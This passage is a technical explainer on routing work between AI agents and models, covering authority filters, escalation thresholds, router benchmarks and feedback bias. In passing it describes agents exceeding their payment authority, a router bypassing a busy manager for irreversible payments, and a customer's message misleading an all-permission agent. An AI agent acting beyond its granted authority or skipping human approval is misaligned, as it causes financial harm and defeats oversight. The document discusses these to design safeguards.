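Here m is how well the agent matches the task, u is its authority, p is its estimated chance of success, and the weights add up to 1. For m, take the similarity scores from the earlier example, 0.95 for billing and 0.80 for finance. Let u be the share of the refund that the agent's limit covers, which is 500/1,800 ≈ 0.28 for the billing agent. The success estimates come from the beta formula. A designer who cares most about the match might choose weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3:

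| Agent | Match | Authority | Success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing agent | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.885 | 0.86 |
| Finance agent A | 0.80 | 1 | 0.864 | 0.84 |
| Finance agent B | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The router uses the sum to choose the billing agent, which isn't authorised to pay $1,800. If the agent's credentials enforce the limit, the payment fails and the router has to start again. Otherwise, the agent exceeds its authority.

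Increasing the weight on authority fixes this case but not every case. If the other two weights keep the same ratio, finance agent A outscores the billing agent once authority's weight passes about 0.13. For a $550 refund, the billing agent's limit covers 91% of the amount, so authority's weight would have to pass 0.54.

The designer could instead score authority as 0 or 1 and give it more than half the total weight, so that an agent with authority would always beat one without it. But the agent with the highest total would still be chosen even if no agent had authority. None of the four agents is allowed to pay a $7,000 refund, so they would all score 0 on authority, and the billing agent would win again.

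Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, use a similar sum to choose between agents:

score = λ₁M + λ₂(ρ × M) − λ₃L

M is the match between the agent's skills and the task, ρ is its reputation and L is its current workload. Because the formula multiplies reputation by match, a good reputation adds nothing when the skills don't fit. The formula has no term for authority. In simulations with 19 agents, choosing by match alone gave a success rate of 89.1%, and adding reputation raised it to 90.4%. The rates varied by about two points from run to run, so the gain could be due to chance. The full system, which also includes workload, incentives and a detector for abnormal behaviour, reached 93.3%.

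DART then draws an agent at random, with probabilities proportional to e^score, so that lower-ranked agents also get some work. Under the published formula, two scores can differ by at most 1, so the highest-scoring agent is at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to get a task as the lowest-scoring one. In a pool of 19, even the lowest-scoring agent has at least a 2% chance of getting each task. That may be acceptable for learning about new agents, but not if the lowest-scoring agent has no permission to do the work.

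### Filter, then rank

The alternative design works in two steps:

1. E = {a : R ⊆ C(a) and limit(a) ≥ x}
2. Choose the agent in E with the highest p(a).

The first step keeps the agents that have every required capability and a limit of at least x, the amount of the refund. As before, only the two finance agents pass, and the router picks A because its estimate of 0.864 is higher than B's 0.80. The billing agent can't be chosen for this refund, however good its record becomes.

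*From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes this design at eBay, where the router chooses between companies that deliver text messages, not between agents. It first removes any provider that lacks, for example, regional support, compliance approval or remaining quota. It then scores the rest, weighting how often users complete the login or registration at 40%, speed at 25%, cost at 15%, and recent incidents and the amount of data at 10% each. Sundar and Morabia put the removal step first so that a provider without approval for a region can't win because it is cheap. They also found that separating the two steps made routing decisions easier to explain during an outage.

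Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends a similar approach for agents in *AGENTREL04-BP02 Classify agents with a thorough capability taxonomy*. A registry lists each agent's capability categories, skills, input and output constraints, performance and dependencies. The router submits a task description and receives a ranked list of the agents that meet the task's requirements. AWS advises companies to update the registry automatically whenever they deploy an agent, because otherwise it will be wrong within weeks. AWS doesn't list permissions among the registry's contents, so a company that routes refunds would have to add them.

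Some factors can be used in both filtering and ranking. *SPFR* (2026), a design for routing tasks across a network of agents, filters by capability, minimum trust, price and deadline. It also excludes agents with a full workload, but below that point workload affects only the ranking.

### The cost of a mistake

Ranking agents by their chance of success ignores what a failure would cost. The expected loss includes both:

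loss(a) = (1 − p(a)) × L(a)

L(a) is the cost if agent a gets the task wrong. The router chooses the agent with the lowest expected loss, but escalates to a human if that loss is more than h, the cost of asking one. Suppose that h is $20, which covers the manager's time and the delay to the customer, and that the manager is always right.

L depends heavily on whether the company can undo the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that leave nothing to undo, actions with an exact inverse, actions that someone can only compensate for at a cost, and permanent ones. The refund could fall into any of the last three classes, depending on how the company pays it:

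| If the refund is wrong | Cost of an error | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company cancels an account credit, using $30 of staff time | $30 | $4 | $6 | Finance agent A |
| The company recovers half the money | $900 | $123 | $180 | Ask the manager |
| The money is gone | $1,800 | $245 | $360 | Ask the manager |

The agents and their records are the same in each row, but A should act alone only in the first.

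The same rule can be written as a minimum chance of success. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent should escalate when:

p < 1 − h/L

For the account credit, the threshold is 0.33, which A easily passes. For the irreversible payment it is 0.989, and under the beta formula A would need 88 successes and no failures to reach it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a threshold of 0.9 for a medical agent and 0.5 for one that summarises content. Under the threshold formula, these values imply that an error is ten times as bad as asking in medicine and twice as bad in summarising. Ten times seems low for many medical decisions, so it is safer to calculate the threshold from how bad an error would be compared with asking than to pick a round number.

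The company can also reduce L by holding each refund for a day and checking it against the payment records, so that it can cancel most wrong refunds before the money leaves. *Revisable by Design* likewise recommends delaying irreversible steps.

The table counts every failure as a wrong payment. If half of A's failures were refunds that it left unfinished, its expected loss on the irreversible payment would be closer to $123. The log should therefore separate failures by type.

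The manager can also be wrong. If the manager is right with probability q, asking costs h + (1 − q)L and the threshold becomes q − h/L. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this threshold for a small language model that can hand over to a larger one. That case is closer to model routing, but the arithmetic is the same for a manager. With q = 0.95, asking about the irreversible refund costs $20 + $90 = $110, well below the $245 cost of A acting alone. With q = 0.87, asking costs $254, so A should pay the refund without asking.

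All of this depends on a realistic estimate of p, and language models are poor at judging when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then choose whether to act or escalate. When told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, some models were as likely to act as to escalate at about 55% accuracy, while others mostly escalated even above 90%. Without that information, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of comparisons.

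GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 87% of cases, up from 65%, when it was told that an error was four times as bad as escalating and was given more time to reason. The models tested were mostly small or are now old, and they decided only whether to act, not which agent to use. Even so, it seems safer for the router's code to calculate the threshold from logged results than for the agent to decide.

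### Defaults, ties and the log

A working policy also has to cover tasks that match no rule and candidates that are almost equal. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench*, publish a compact format for this. Their router chooses between methods of running an agent on business questions, such as having several copies debate the answer. The methods share one underlying model and have no permissions of their own, so this is neither model routing nor role routing. A language model studies earlier runs and writes a policy with four parts:

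- **default_agent** is the method to use when no rule applies.
- **rules** each contain a condition, a choice, a one-sentence rationale and a confidence level. A condition can refer to the type of task, its difficulty, or features such as whether it includes a table.
- **min_margin** is set to 0.01. Presumably, a smaller lead than this counts as a tie.
- **tie_breaker** favours the default method, the simpler method or one particular method called ACE.

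The resulting router scored 0.729 on the benchmark's questions, against 0.725 for the best single method. Its policy has no field for authority. Answering questions doesn't require one, but a refund policy in this format would need that field in every rule. The default agent for refunds should also have little authority, such as a triage agent that can read requests but not pay anyone.

With a margin of 0.01, finance agent A beats B because its estimate is 0.064 higher. But that lead is based on only 23 tasks, so a margin of 0.10 might be more sensible. The two agents would then tie, and the tie-breaker could be the longer record. For small refunds, it could instead be the shorter record, so that B gains experience.

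A margin can also stop a router from switching back and forth between two similar candidates. At eBay, a new provider had to lead by 2 points on a scale of about 100 before the router switched. Sundar and Morabia's team raised the margin to 3.5 points after an incident review found that the router might still oscillate.

The router should also log each choice in enough detail for someone to check it later. At eBay, the log includes the policy version, the candidates, the result of each filter, the scores, the choice, the reason and the outcome. An engineer can use it to find out which filter excluded a provider, or whether a policy change came before a shift in traffic. For the refund, if the company pays it as an account credit, an entry might look like this:

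| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Refund of $1,800 for a duplicate charge, paid as account credit |
| Policy version | 12 |
| Excluded | Support agent: cannot open processor records, limit $100. Billing agent: limit $500 |
| Expected loss | Finance agent A: $4. Finance agent B: $6 |
| Cost of asking | $20 |
| Choice and reason | Finance agent A, lowest expected loss |
| Outcome | To be added after a check of the payment records |

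### Fallback chains

The chosen agent may be busy or fail, so AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration* recommends an ordered fallback chain for every critical agent, with a note of how much quality is lost at each step. When a tool fails, AWS suggests trying an equivalent tool, then a reduced service, then a person, and telling users when quality drops. A chain for the refund could run from finance agent A to finance agent B, then to the billing agent, which would only prepare the refund form, and finally to the manager. AWS also warns that companies often set up fallback chains and never test them, so they discover the gaps during a real failure.

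Every agent in the chain must pass the same authority check as the first. The billing agent can find and reverse a duplicate charge as well as A can, so a chain based only on capability could assign it the whole $1,800 refund.

Hivenet's router sends requests to machines running AI models. According to its *fallback chains* documentation, each fallback step can have its own filters, but no step can change the requested model or the type of task. A refund router should likewise fix the required authority so that later steps can't loosen it.

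The router can also cause a double refund if it falls back too soon. Finance agent A might send the money but crash before reporting it, and finance agent B would then send it again. *Nexus* (2026), a platform for running agents on cloud servers and users' own devices, keeps a journal of completed actions to prevent this. In tests that interrupted the agents, they repeated six file entries per task without the journal and none with it. An agent can still crash after an action but before its journal entry, so Nexus suspends automatic retries in that case. The refund router should check the payment records before it passes the task to B.

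### When the filters leave no candidate

A filter can leave the router with no candidates, and each extra requirement makes this more likely. If an agent has a 70% chance of passing each of five independent filters, it has a 17% chance of passing them all. With four such agents, there is a 48% chance that none passes all five. In the refund example, requiring an estimated success rate of 0.9 would rule out the billing agent and both finance agents, whatever the amount. When every provider fails, Sundar and Morabia's router can queue the request, retry later, show the user a message or call an operator, depending on the policy.

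Strict filters can also overload the agents with the most authority. A $510 refund has to go to a finance agent even if both finance agents have long queues and the billing agent is idle. A weighted sum can take the queues into account and spread the work.

A company may accept less of one quality in an agent for more of another, which is a good reason to rank agents by a weighted sum of speed, cost, workload and past results. It is a weaker reason to include authority in the sum. If many refunds fall just above the billing agent's $500 limit, whoever owns the money can see this in the log and raise the limit. A weighted sum that included authority would in effect raise it without anyone deciding to.

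The manager can also become overloaded, which makes asking less worthwhile. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent can search for an answer before it asks a person. In one worked example, it asks immediately when the penalty for asking is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when the penalty is 8, and after six when it is 60. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) calculates how sure a robot must be of its diagnosis to attempt a repair without asking. Raising the penalty for a question from 1 to 6 lowers this threshold from 0.82 to 0.24, and at a penalty of 10 the robot never asks.

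The same could happen with refunds. If a long queue raises the cost of asking from $20 to $300, an irreversible payment by A, with an expected loss of $245, becomes the cheaper option, and the router lets A pay because the manager is busy. To prevent this, a designer can require human approval for irreversible actions regardless of the cost comparison. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions into five classes by how reversible they are, and by default requires a person to be asked before any action in the three least reversible classes. The gate supplements limits on authority and severity.

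## Does routing beat simpler ways of assigning work?

A router takes effort to build and maintain, so it is worth having only if it does better than simpler options. Instead of routing between language models, a company could send everything to one good model or pick between two at random. Instead of routing between specialised roles, it could give all the tools to a single agent. In recent tests of model routing, routers have rarely beaten the simple options by much and have often lost to them. The evidence on roles is thinner, and a company may need separate roles for reasons other than accuracy.

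### Commercial routers against a random choice

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial model routers in 14 settings. They used 800 queries, split equally among eight categories, including coding, maths, office work and tool use. They work for Fastino Labs, an AI company that made none of the six routers.

They compared each router with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheap model, and Claude Opus 5, the most accurate of the 26 models they ran. To make the comparison fair, they set the odds so that the random choice cost as much as the router. For example, if the strong model costs $100 per 1,000 queries, the cheap one $4 and the router $52, the random choice uses the strong model half the time.

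| Router | Settings tested | Accuracy compared with the random choice |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 1 | −1.0 points |
| Nadir | 2 | −1.4 and −1.8 |
| Azure | 2 | −2.2 and −8.4 |
| OpenRouter | 6 | −2.0 to −8.8 |
| Not Diamond | 2 | −4.1 and −8.8 |
| Orca | 1 | −10.5 |

None of the routers beat random choice. Only vLLM's router came within the margin of error of it, and Wang and colleagues had fitted that router to their own training data, which probably helped it. Some of the routers couldn't use the newest models, but they still didn't beat random choice when it was limited to models they could use.

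### Four patterns in the routers' choices

Wang and colleagues identify four patterns that most of the routers share to some degree:

- Difficulty blindness: hard queries were barely more likely than easy ones to go to a strong model. On a scale where 1 means that harder queries always go to stronger models and 0 means that difficulty makes no difference, no router scored above 0.20.
- Length reversal: queries that need long answers tend to be harder, yet five of the 14 settings tended to send them to cheaper models.
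- Semantic matching: most routers sent nearly all the queries from one source, such as a set of maths problems, to the same model, although some were much harder than others.
- Roster suboptimality: most routers chose among many models that were poor value, and some lacked the best ones.

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) also found that routers choose a model by the query's category. One router tested sent every coding and maths query to the strongest model, even when a simpler one would have been good enough. It sent attempts to get around a model's safety rules to weaker models, which made harmful answers more likely.

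Difficulty blindness is less irrational than it sounds. In the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for exams, a model with ability θ answers a query of difficulty d correctly with probability:

σ(θ − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

The gain from using a strong model with ability θ₁ instead of a weak one with ability θ₂ is therefore:

gain = σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

This gain is largest when d is halfway between the two abilities, and it shrinks towards zero for very easy and very hard queries. With θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0:

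| Difficulty d | Strong model | Weak model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (easy) | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| 1 (middling) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 5 (very hard) | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

A cheap model and an expensive one usually both get easy queries right and very hard ones wrong, so the choice between them matters most for queries of intermediate difficulty. When Wang and colleagues moved one fifth of the queries from a cheap model to an expensive one, accuracy was 6.3 points higher if they moved the second-hardest fifth than if they moved the hardest.

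Length reversal has a similar advantage, because a strong model costs less when its answer is short. Sending the fifth of queries with the shortest answers to the strong model gave an accuracy only 1.6 points below sending the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the cost. Judging routers on accuracy and cost therefore favours those that don't send the hardest queries to the strong model. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. If both models would fail, using the cheaper one saves money, but Wang and colleagues think most users would still want the stronger model to try. They accept that some readers will disagree.

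These patterns can raise a router's score on accuracy and cost, so they don't easily explain why the routers lost to a random choice on the same measure. Wang and colleagues think a poor selection of models is the more likely cause. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so a router choosing between the two had little to gain. Even with perfect information about each query's difficulty, a router gained at most one point from having more than two models. Wang and colleagues also built a two-model router that avoids all four patterns, and it did no better than chance either. For a company, picking two good models seems to matter more than how it routes between them.

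### Academic routers and the accuracy plateau

Routing can still help when models have different strengths. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten model routers, using results from 33 models on 21 sets of tasks. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than the best single model, GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others did not beat GPT-5. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate, although it chose from a different pool of models. The router with the best balance of accuracy and cost, Avengers-Pro, uses a fairly simple method based on grouping similar queries.

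More elaborate methods seem to add little. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 methods on five benchmarks and found that the top five differed by an average of 0.22 points. A method that just looks up similar past queries came second overall, with 76.95% against 77.01% for the winner. The best routers still scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, a hypothetical router that always picks a model with a correct answer.

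Lu and colleagues argue that routers mostly learn which models are good in general, not which one can answer a particular query. As a result, they do worst on queries that only a few models get right. Ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and more thorough training together raised accuracy by an average of just 1.24 points. This fits the results of *Agent-as-a-Router*, in which past scores helped, but a lookup table used them about as well as a language model did.

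### Paying too much for the strongest model

A router that favours generally strong models can also waste money. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) gave model routers increasingly large budgets. On a benchmark with 11 models, several routers ended up sending almost every query to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive. An oracle that picked the cheapest model that answered correctly used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries.

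To find the cause, Lai and colleagues split each router's score for model i on query x into two parts:

Sᵢ(x) = S̄ᵢ + rᵢ(x)

S̄ᵢ is the model's average score over all queries, and rᵢ(x) is the adjustment for this query. If two models would answer equally well, random errors in the adjustments should favour the expensive one about half the time. A higher average for the expensive model shifts the comparison towards it on every query.

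One router preferred the more expensive of two equally good models 97.6% of the time, and 98.6% of the time when it used only the averages. With only the adjustments, this router and two other types did so 46% to 49% of the time. A larger budget lets the router act on the preference but doesn't create it. This happened often because 94.7% of the benchmark's queries had equally good models at different prices.

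Removing the averages altogether often leads routers to make more mistakes, because the averages also contain useful information. Lai and colleagues instead trained a router, EquiRouter, to rank models by quality and prefer the cheaper one when quality is about equal. The main benefit is lower cost. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, EquiRouter's accuracy was 76.79%, about the same as the other leading methods.

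Lai and colleagues tested only models, but a role router could make a similar mistake. If it sent every refund to a finance agent because finance agents can handle refunds up to $5,000, a $40 refund would go to an agent with far more authority than the task requires. When several agents are equally likely to succeed, it is sensible to choose the one with the lowest limit that still covers the task.

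### How much a better router could gain

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, argues that the oracle is an unfair target, so the large gap below it may overstate how much routers can improve. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The oracle counts a query as solved if any model's recorded answer was correct, whereas a router must choose one model before it has any answers.

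Suppose ten models each have an independent 10% chance of answering a query correctly. A router has a 10% chance of success whichever model it picks. An oracle, which succeeds whenever at least one of the ten is right, has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65.1% chance. Its 55-point lead is entirely due to luck, so no router could close it.

In practice, the effect is much smaller. Chen analysed 30 recorded answers to each question from each of 11 models and calculated how far the oracle exceeded the best possible result from choosing one model per question. The difference was 0.37 points on school maths, 3.54 on competition maths and 5.10 on graduate-level science. These models ran at a low randomness setting, so the effect could be larger in other systems. In a similar check, Lu and colleagues asked each model ten times and counted the majority result, and about 93% of the gap remained.

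The objection is therefore correct but explains only a small part of the gap. A router may not be able to close the rest, because Chen's upper limit applies to a router given each model's exact chance of success on each question. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the wording of a query gives only weak clues about those chances.

### When the tasks change

Routers can also fail on work that differs from their training examples. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) trained routers on everyday instructions to choose the smallest of four Gemma 4 models that would do the job. Accuracy was 78.7% on instructions of the same kind but only 39.2% on medical exam questions.

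The router did poorly on the medical questions because it had barely learned to route. The smallest model was the right choice for about 79% of the training examples, so the router learned to choose it almost every time. Routers that received random numbers instead of information about the queries did just as well on the everyday instructions. On the medical questions, the smallest model alone scored 38.1%, about the same as the router, while the largest scored 88.8%.

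Garg and Sagtani also report that the router sent 621 hard queries to a model that was too small and only one query to a model that was too large. These counts appear to come from the 3,000 everyday test instructions, not the medical questions, because a router that is right 79.27% of the time makes about 622 mistakes in 3,000.

Giving more weight to the less common right answers made a router use all four models, but its accuracy on the everyday instructions fell to 41.6%. A company can detect this kind of failure by counting how often its router picks each candidate and by comparing the router with one that always makes the same choice. The same checks would help with roles when most requests belong to one agent, as in IBM's monitoring system.

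### From models to roles

The results so far all come from model routing, where every candidate can at least attempt every query. That is why a random choice does so well. Roles differ in tools, data and permissions, so a random choice between them can fail completely. If the company picked at random between the support agent and finance agent A for the $1,800 refund, half the time it would pick an agent that can't pay it.

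The choice between finance agents A and B is much more like model routing, because they have the same tools and limit. Their estimated success rates are 86.4% and 80%, so picking at random would succeed about 83% of the time, only three points less than always choosing A. Most of the benefit of routing this refund comes from ruling out the agents that can't do it.

A more realistic alternative is a single generalist agent with all the tools and permissions. Let s be the success rate of the right specialist, m the success rate when the router picks the wrong one, and g the success rate of the generalist. If s is greater than m, routing to specialists does better when the router is right with a probability r of more than:

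r > (g − m) / (s − m)

Suppose the specialists succeed 92% of the time and the generalist 85%. If every misrouted task fails, the router has to be right more than 92.4% of the time for routing to beat the generalist. If half the misrouted tasks still succeed, perhaps because the wrong agent sends them back, the threshold falls to 83.3%. FlyRoute, which chose the correct expert for 89.83% of questions at Huawei, would meet the second threshold but not the first. A company that can't make its router more accurate may therefore do better by making misroutes easier to correct.

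### One agent or a specialised team

The formula assumes that specialists are better than a generalist, which isn't always true. The largest controlled comparison so far is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT. It tested single agents and four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools and computing budget.

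| Type of task | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | 34.6% |

The table shows only the best of the four kinds of team for each type of task, which makes teams look better than they were overall. Averaged over all the results, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. The results ranged from 80.8% better in financial analysis to 70% worse in the planning game.

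Much of the difference comes from whether the work divides into independent parts. In financial analysis, one agent can read news about regulation while others study company filings and operations, and an orchestrator then combines their findings. In the planning game, a single agent can look up a recipe, move the ingredients and make the item in three steps, so a team adds messages without saving any work.

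Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, since it comes from six benchmarks and workplace tasks are a mild exception. A single agent also got about three times as many successes per token as a team run by an orchestrator.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about specialised roles. It tested whether dividing up work helps, but every agent had the same tools, so it couldn't show whether agents with different tools or permissions do better. The token budgets were also small, at about 4,800 per trial, and the models are now old.

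#### Newer teams with larger budgets

Teams of agents do better than single agents in some recent experiments on long tasks. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) gave agents a program they could run but not read, and asked them to write a working copy. A lead agent could delegate planning, coding or checking to other agents. Teams beat a single agent but cost three to seven times as much, so part of the gain may come from the extra computing.

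Which stages the lead delegated made a large difference, and the best choice depended on which part of the task was hardest. Delegating only the planning worked as well as delegating all three stages, at half the cost, because the hard part was working out what the program did. Cheap models were also good enough for planning. A strong lead with cheap planners got 47.5% of the improvement of an all-strong team for 13.9% of the extra cost, but with cheap coders it did worse than a strong agent working alone. On another benchmark, where the agents received an outline of the code, delegating the coding helped most.

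Two other experiments on coordination come closer to holding resources equal. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), one team of ten agents beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of 12 tasks. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team and a single agent tried to improve the same software. After each had spent $300, the team had reached 2.13 times the starting performance and the single agent 1.65 times. In a second setting, the two were close after spending $200 each. The single agent took 20 hours to spend that much, while the team spent $509 in the same time and kept improving. A team can therefore be useful when time is short, even if it achieves no more improvement per dollar.

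#### Specialisation itself

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) compared prompts that gave agents professional labels with prompts that gave them no role, and found that the labels gave no gain. To outperform a generalist, a specialist probably needs something more substantial than a label, such as different tools, data or detailed instructions.

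Agents built for a specific job can be much more efficient than general ones. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) compared a specialist system with two general coding assistants, Roo and Cline, at building agents for ten structured workflows. The specialist system used about 55,000 tokens per agent, while the assistants used more than a million. Its agents also missed fewer required tool calls, an average of 0.86 against 2.05 for Cline's and 1.76 for Roo's. But the specialist system worked from structured specifications, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation.

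*Economy of Minds* (2026) had agents bid for the right to act on financial research tasks. One agent had all four tools and the others were specialists, but the specialists still won many of the auctions. According to the paper, this was because the generalist's instructions had to cover everything, while each specialist's could focus on one kind of problem. An agent can win an auction without giving a better answer, so this is only indirect evidence of an advantage.

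Even with well-designed roles, the choice of model matters. Like the *AgentOpt* report, *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) found that a team's accuracy depends on which model fills which role. A company comparing a team with a single agent should therefore try more than one assignment of models before rejecting the team.

### When roles have to be separate

A company may need separate roles even when one agent would be just as accurate. An agent with every permission could pay out $5,000 while answering a routine question, either by mistake or because a customer's message misled it, but an agent that can only read records could not.

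*Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends narrowly limited agents for this reason. One example is an assistant that can read and summarise web pages but can't click, type or open new tabs. It can guide a user through a cloud provider's website without risk of changing the settings.

Role routing is necessary, whatever its effect on accuracy, when:

- company policy or the law forbids one agent from holding all the permissions, for example because one agent must prepare a payment and another must release it;
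- the task needs data that only some agents may read, such as medical records;
- only one agent can reach the necessary tool or data, such as an agent that belongs to a supplier.

A small loss of accuracy can be worth accepting when the aim is to limit harm. An agent with a $100 limit that makes slightly more mistakes may cost the company less than a more accurate agent with a $5,000 limit.

Separate roles provide this protection only if their permissions differ in practice. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes a system in which a main agent, Assistant, can start a helper, Generalist, which has fewer tools and can't start other agents. But both can run commands on the computer with the same settings and restrictions, and they had the same effective authority on the commands tested. So sending a task to Generalist would not make those commands safer.

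A company can also limit authority without separate roles by giving one agent temporary permissions for each task and enforcing them outside the agent. This removes the risk of choosing the wrong agent, but a person or program still has to decide which permissions each task needs. Granting too many is as dangerous as routing the task to an agent with too much authority.

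## How can a router's own choices distort what it learns?

If finance agent A pays the $1,800 refund, the log gains one result for A but no information about how B would have done. Because of this selective feedback, a router's estimates of its agents can be badly wrong even when every entry in its log is true.

### An unlucky start

Suppose one agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and another on 70%, and the router tries each of them once. The chance that the weaker agent succeeds and the stronger one fails is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If that happens, the beta formula gives the weaker agent an estimate of 2/3 and the stronger one 1/3. A router that always picks the higher estimate then sends every task to the weaker agent. That agent's estimate soon settles near 0.70, while the stronger agent's stays at 1/3 because it gets no more tasks.

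The router goes back to the stronger agent only if the weaker one's estimate drops below 1/3 (assume that a tie changes nothing). Four failures in a row would do it, and each success along the way means that two more failures are needed. Let u be the chance that the weaker agent ever gets one step closer to the switch. A failure gains the step at once, while a success sets it back two steps, so that it has three to gain:

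u = 0.3 + 0.7u³

The solution is u ≈ 0.324. The switch is four steps away, so the chance that it ever happens is u⁴ ≈ 1.1%. About three quarters of that chance comes from the next four tasks. If the router is still using the weaker agent after a few dozen tasks, it will almost certainly never switch.

While the router is stuck, 300 of every 1,000 tasks fail instead of 200. Averaged over all possible starts, this start alone adds about 14 failures per 1,000 tasks, and other starts can also leave it stuck.

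A router's underestimates last longer than its overestimates. An overrated agent gets work, and the results correct the estimate, but an underrated agent gets no work, so its estimate stays wrong. Finance agent B may be underrated, since there is a 42% chance that it is more reliable than A. But A's estimate is higher, so the router gives B no refund tasks until A has a bad run, such as two failures in a row. The uncertainty bonus in a bandit rule prevents the router from ignoring an agent permanently, because a neglected agent's bonus keeps growing until the router tries it again.

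### Routers that see one result per task

The cost of selective feedback is easiest to measure in model routing, because researchers can run every model on every task and then hide most of the results from the router. Li, Emelin and colleagues (2026), in *RouterWorld*, did this with 13 routers, seven models and roughly 50,000 conversational tasks. The aim was to pick the fastest model that would answer correctly. They tested two kinds of partial feedback:

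- In Cold-Start, the log has one result per task, from a model picked at random, and the router trains on this log once.
- In Voyager, tasks arrive over five rounds. The router trains on the results so far and chooses models for the next batch, and it receives only the results of its own choices.

The table compares full feedback with Cold-Start for four of the routers.

| Router | Correct, full feedback | Correct, Cold-Start | Fastest correct model, full feedback | Fastest correct model, Cold-Start |
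|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avenger | 45.9% | 89.1% | 32.4% | 9.1% |
| Small neural network | 52.0% | 83.6% | 38.2% | 14.6% |
| Lookup of similar queries | 52.3% | 71.8% | 34.4% | 14.9% |
| BaRP | 76.6% | 88.6% | 21.5% | 9.7% |
| Always the largest model | 89.1% | 89.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Avenger, which groups similar queries and ranks the models within each group, chose the largest model every time. The other routers also shifted towards larger models. Li and colleagues explain that one result per task doesn't show whether a faster model would also have been right, so the router favours the larger one.

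The collapse made answers slower but no less accurate. A company that cared only about accuracy would prefer the collapsed Avenger to the one trained on full feedback. Some of the shift comes from how the researchers adapted the routers. Avenger ranked models by speed and accuracy when it had full feedback but by accuracy alone in Cold-Start, because its speed ranking needs every model's result. Several others, including the neural network and the lookup, were trained only on tasks the logged model got right. The largest model is right most often, so it dominated those examples. FlyRoute, which stores only successes, could develop a similar bias towards agents that are usually right but slow or expensive.

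In Voyager, where the routers' own choices shaped their data, more rounds barely helped the neural network or the lookup. BaRP improved from 0.294 to 0.320 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards correct and fast choices. It learns by trial and error and gets a small reward during training for varying its choices. Li and colleagues conclude that variety in the data matters more than volume. That is plausible, but the evidence is one router with a modest gain, and BaRP differs from the others in more than its exploration. BaRP can also collapse into choosing a single model. On multi-step tasks with six models to choose from, its Cold-Start results were identical to those of always using one small model, which completed 23% of the tasks, compared with 60% for the largest model.

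The routers also reproduced the patterns of choices in their training logs. When Li and colleagues replaced the log of random choices with a log of a language model's choices, no router trained on it did better than the language model itself.

In *OrcaRouter*, Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of exploring with partial feedback. They tested their own company's router on 8,400 queries with ten models, using a score that combines accuracy and cost.

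| What the router learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing: always DeepSeek-chat | 70.3 |
| Chosen model's results, with an uncertainty bonus | 69.8 |
| Chosen model's results, with Thompson sampling | 70.0 |
| Chosen model's results, with occasional random choices | 70.7 |
| Chosen model's results, after trying every model a set number of times | 70.7 |
| All models' results on separate prompts, then the chosen model's | 72.1 |
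| All models' results on the test queries themselves | 73.5 to 74.1 |

Thompson sampling draws a random value from the range of plausible estimates for each model and picks the model with the highest draw. Here it narrowed to about two of the ten models, one of which got 73% of the queries. None of the routers that learned only from their own choices beat the single best model by more than half a point. The last row's gain of more than three points from full feedback is inflated because those routers had already seen the test queries. The router that scored 72.1 had not, so its score is a fairer guide, although it also had extra training data.

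### How work concentrates on a few agents

Agents that share a market can suffer the same lock-in on a larger scale. If every buyer reads the same public reputations, an agent that is unlucky early on loses work from all of them at once.

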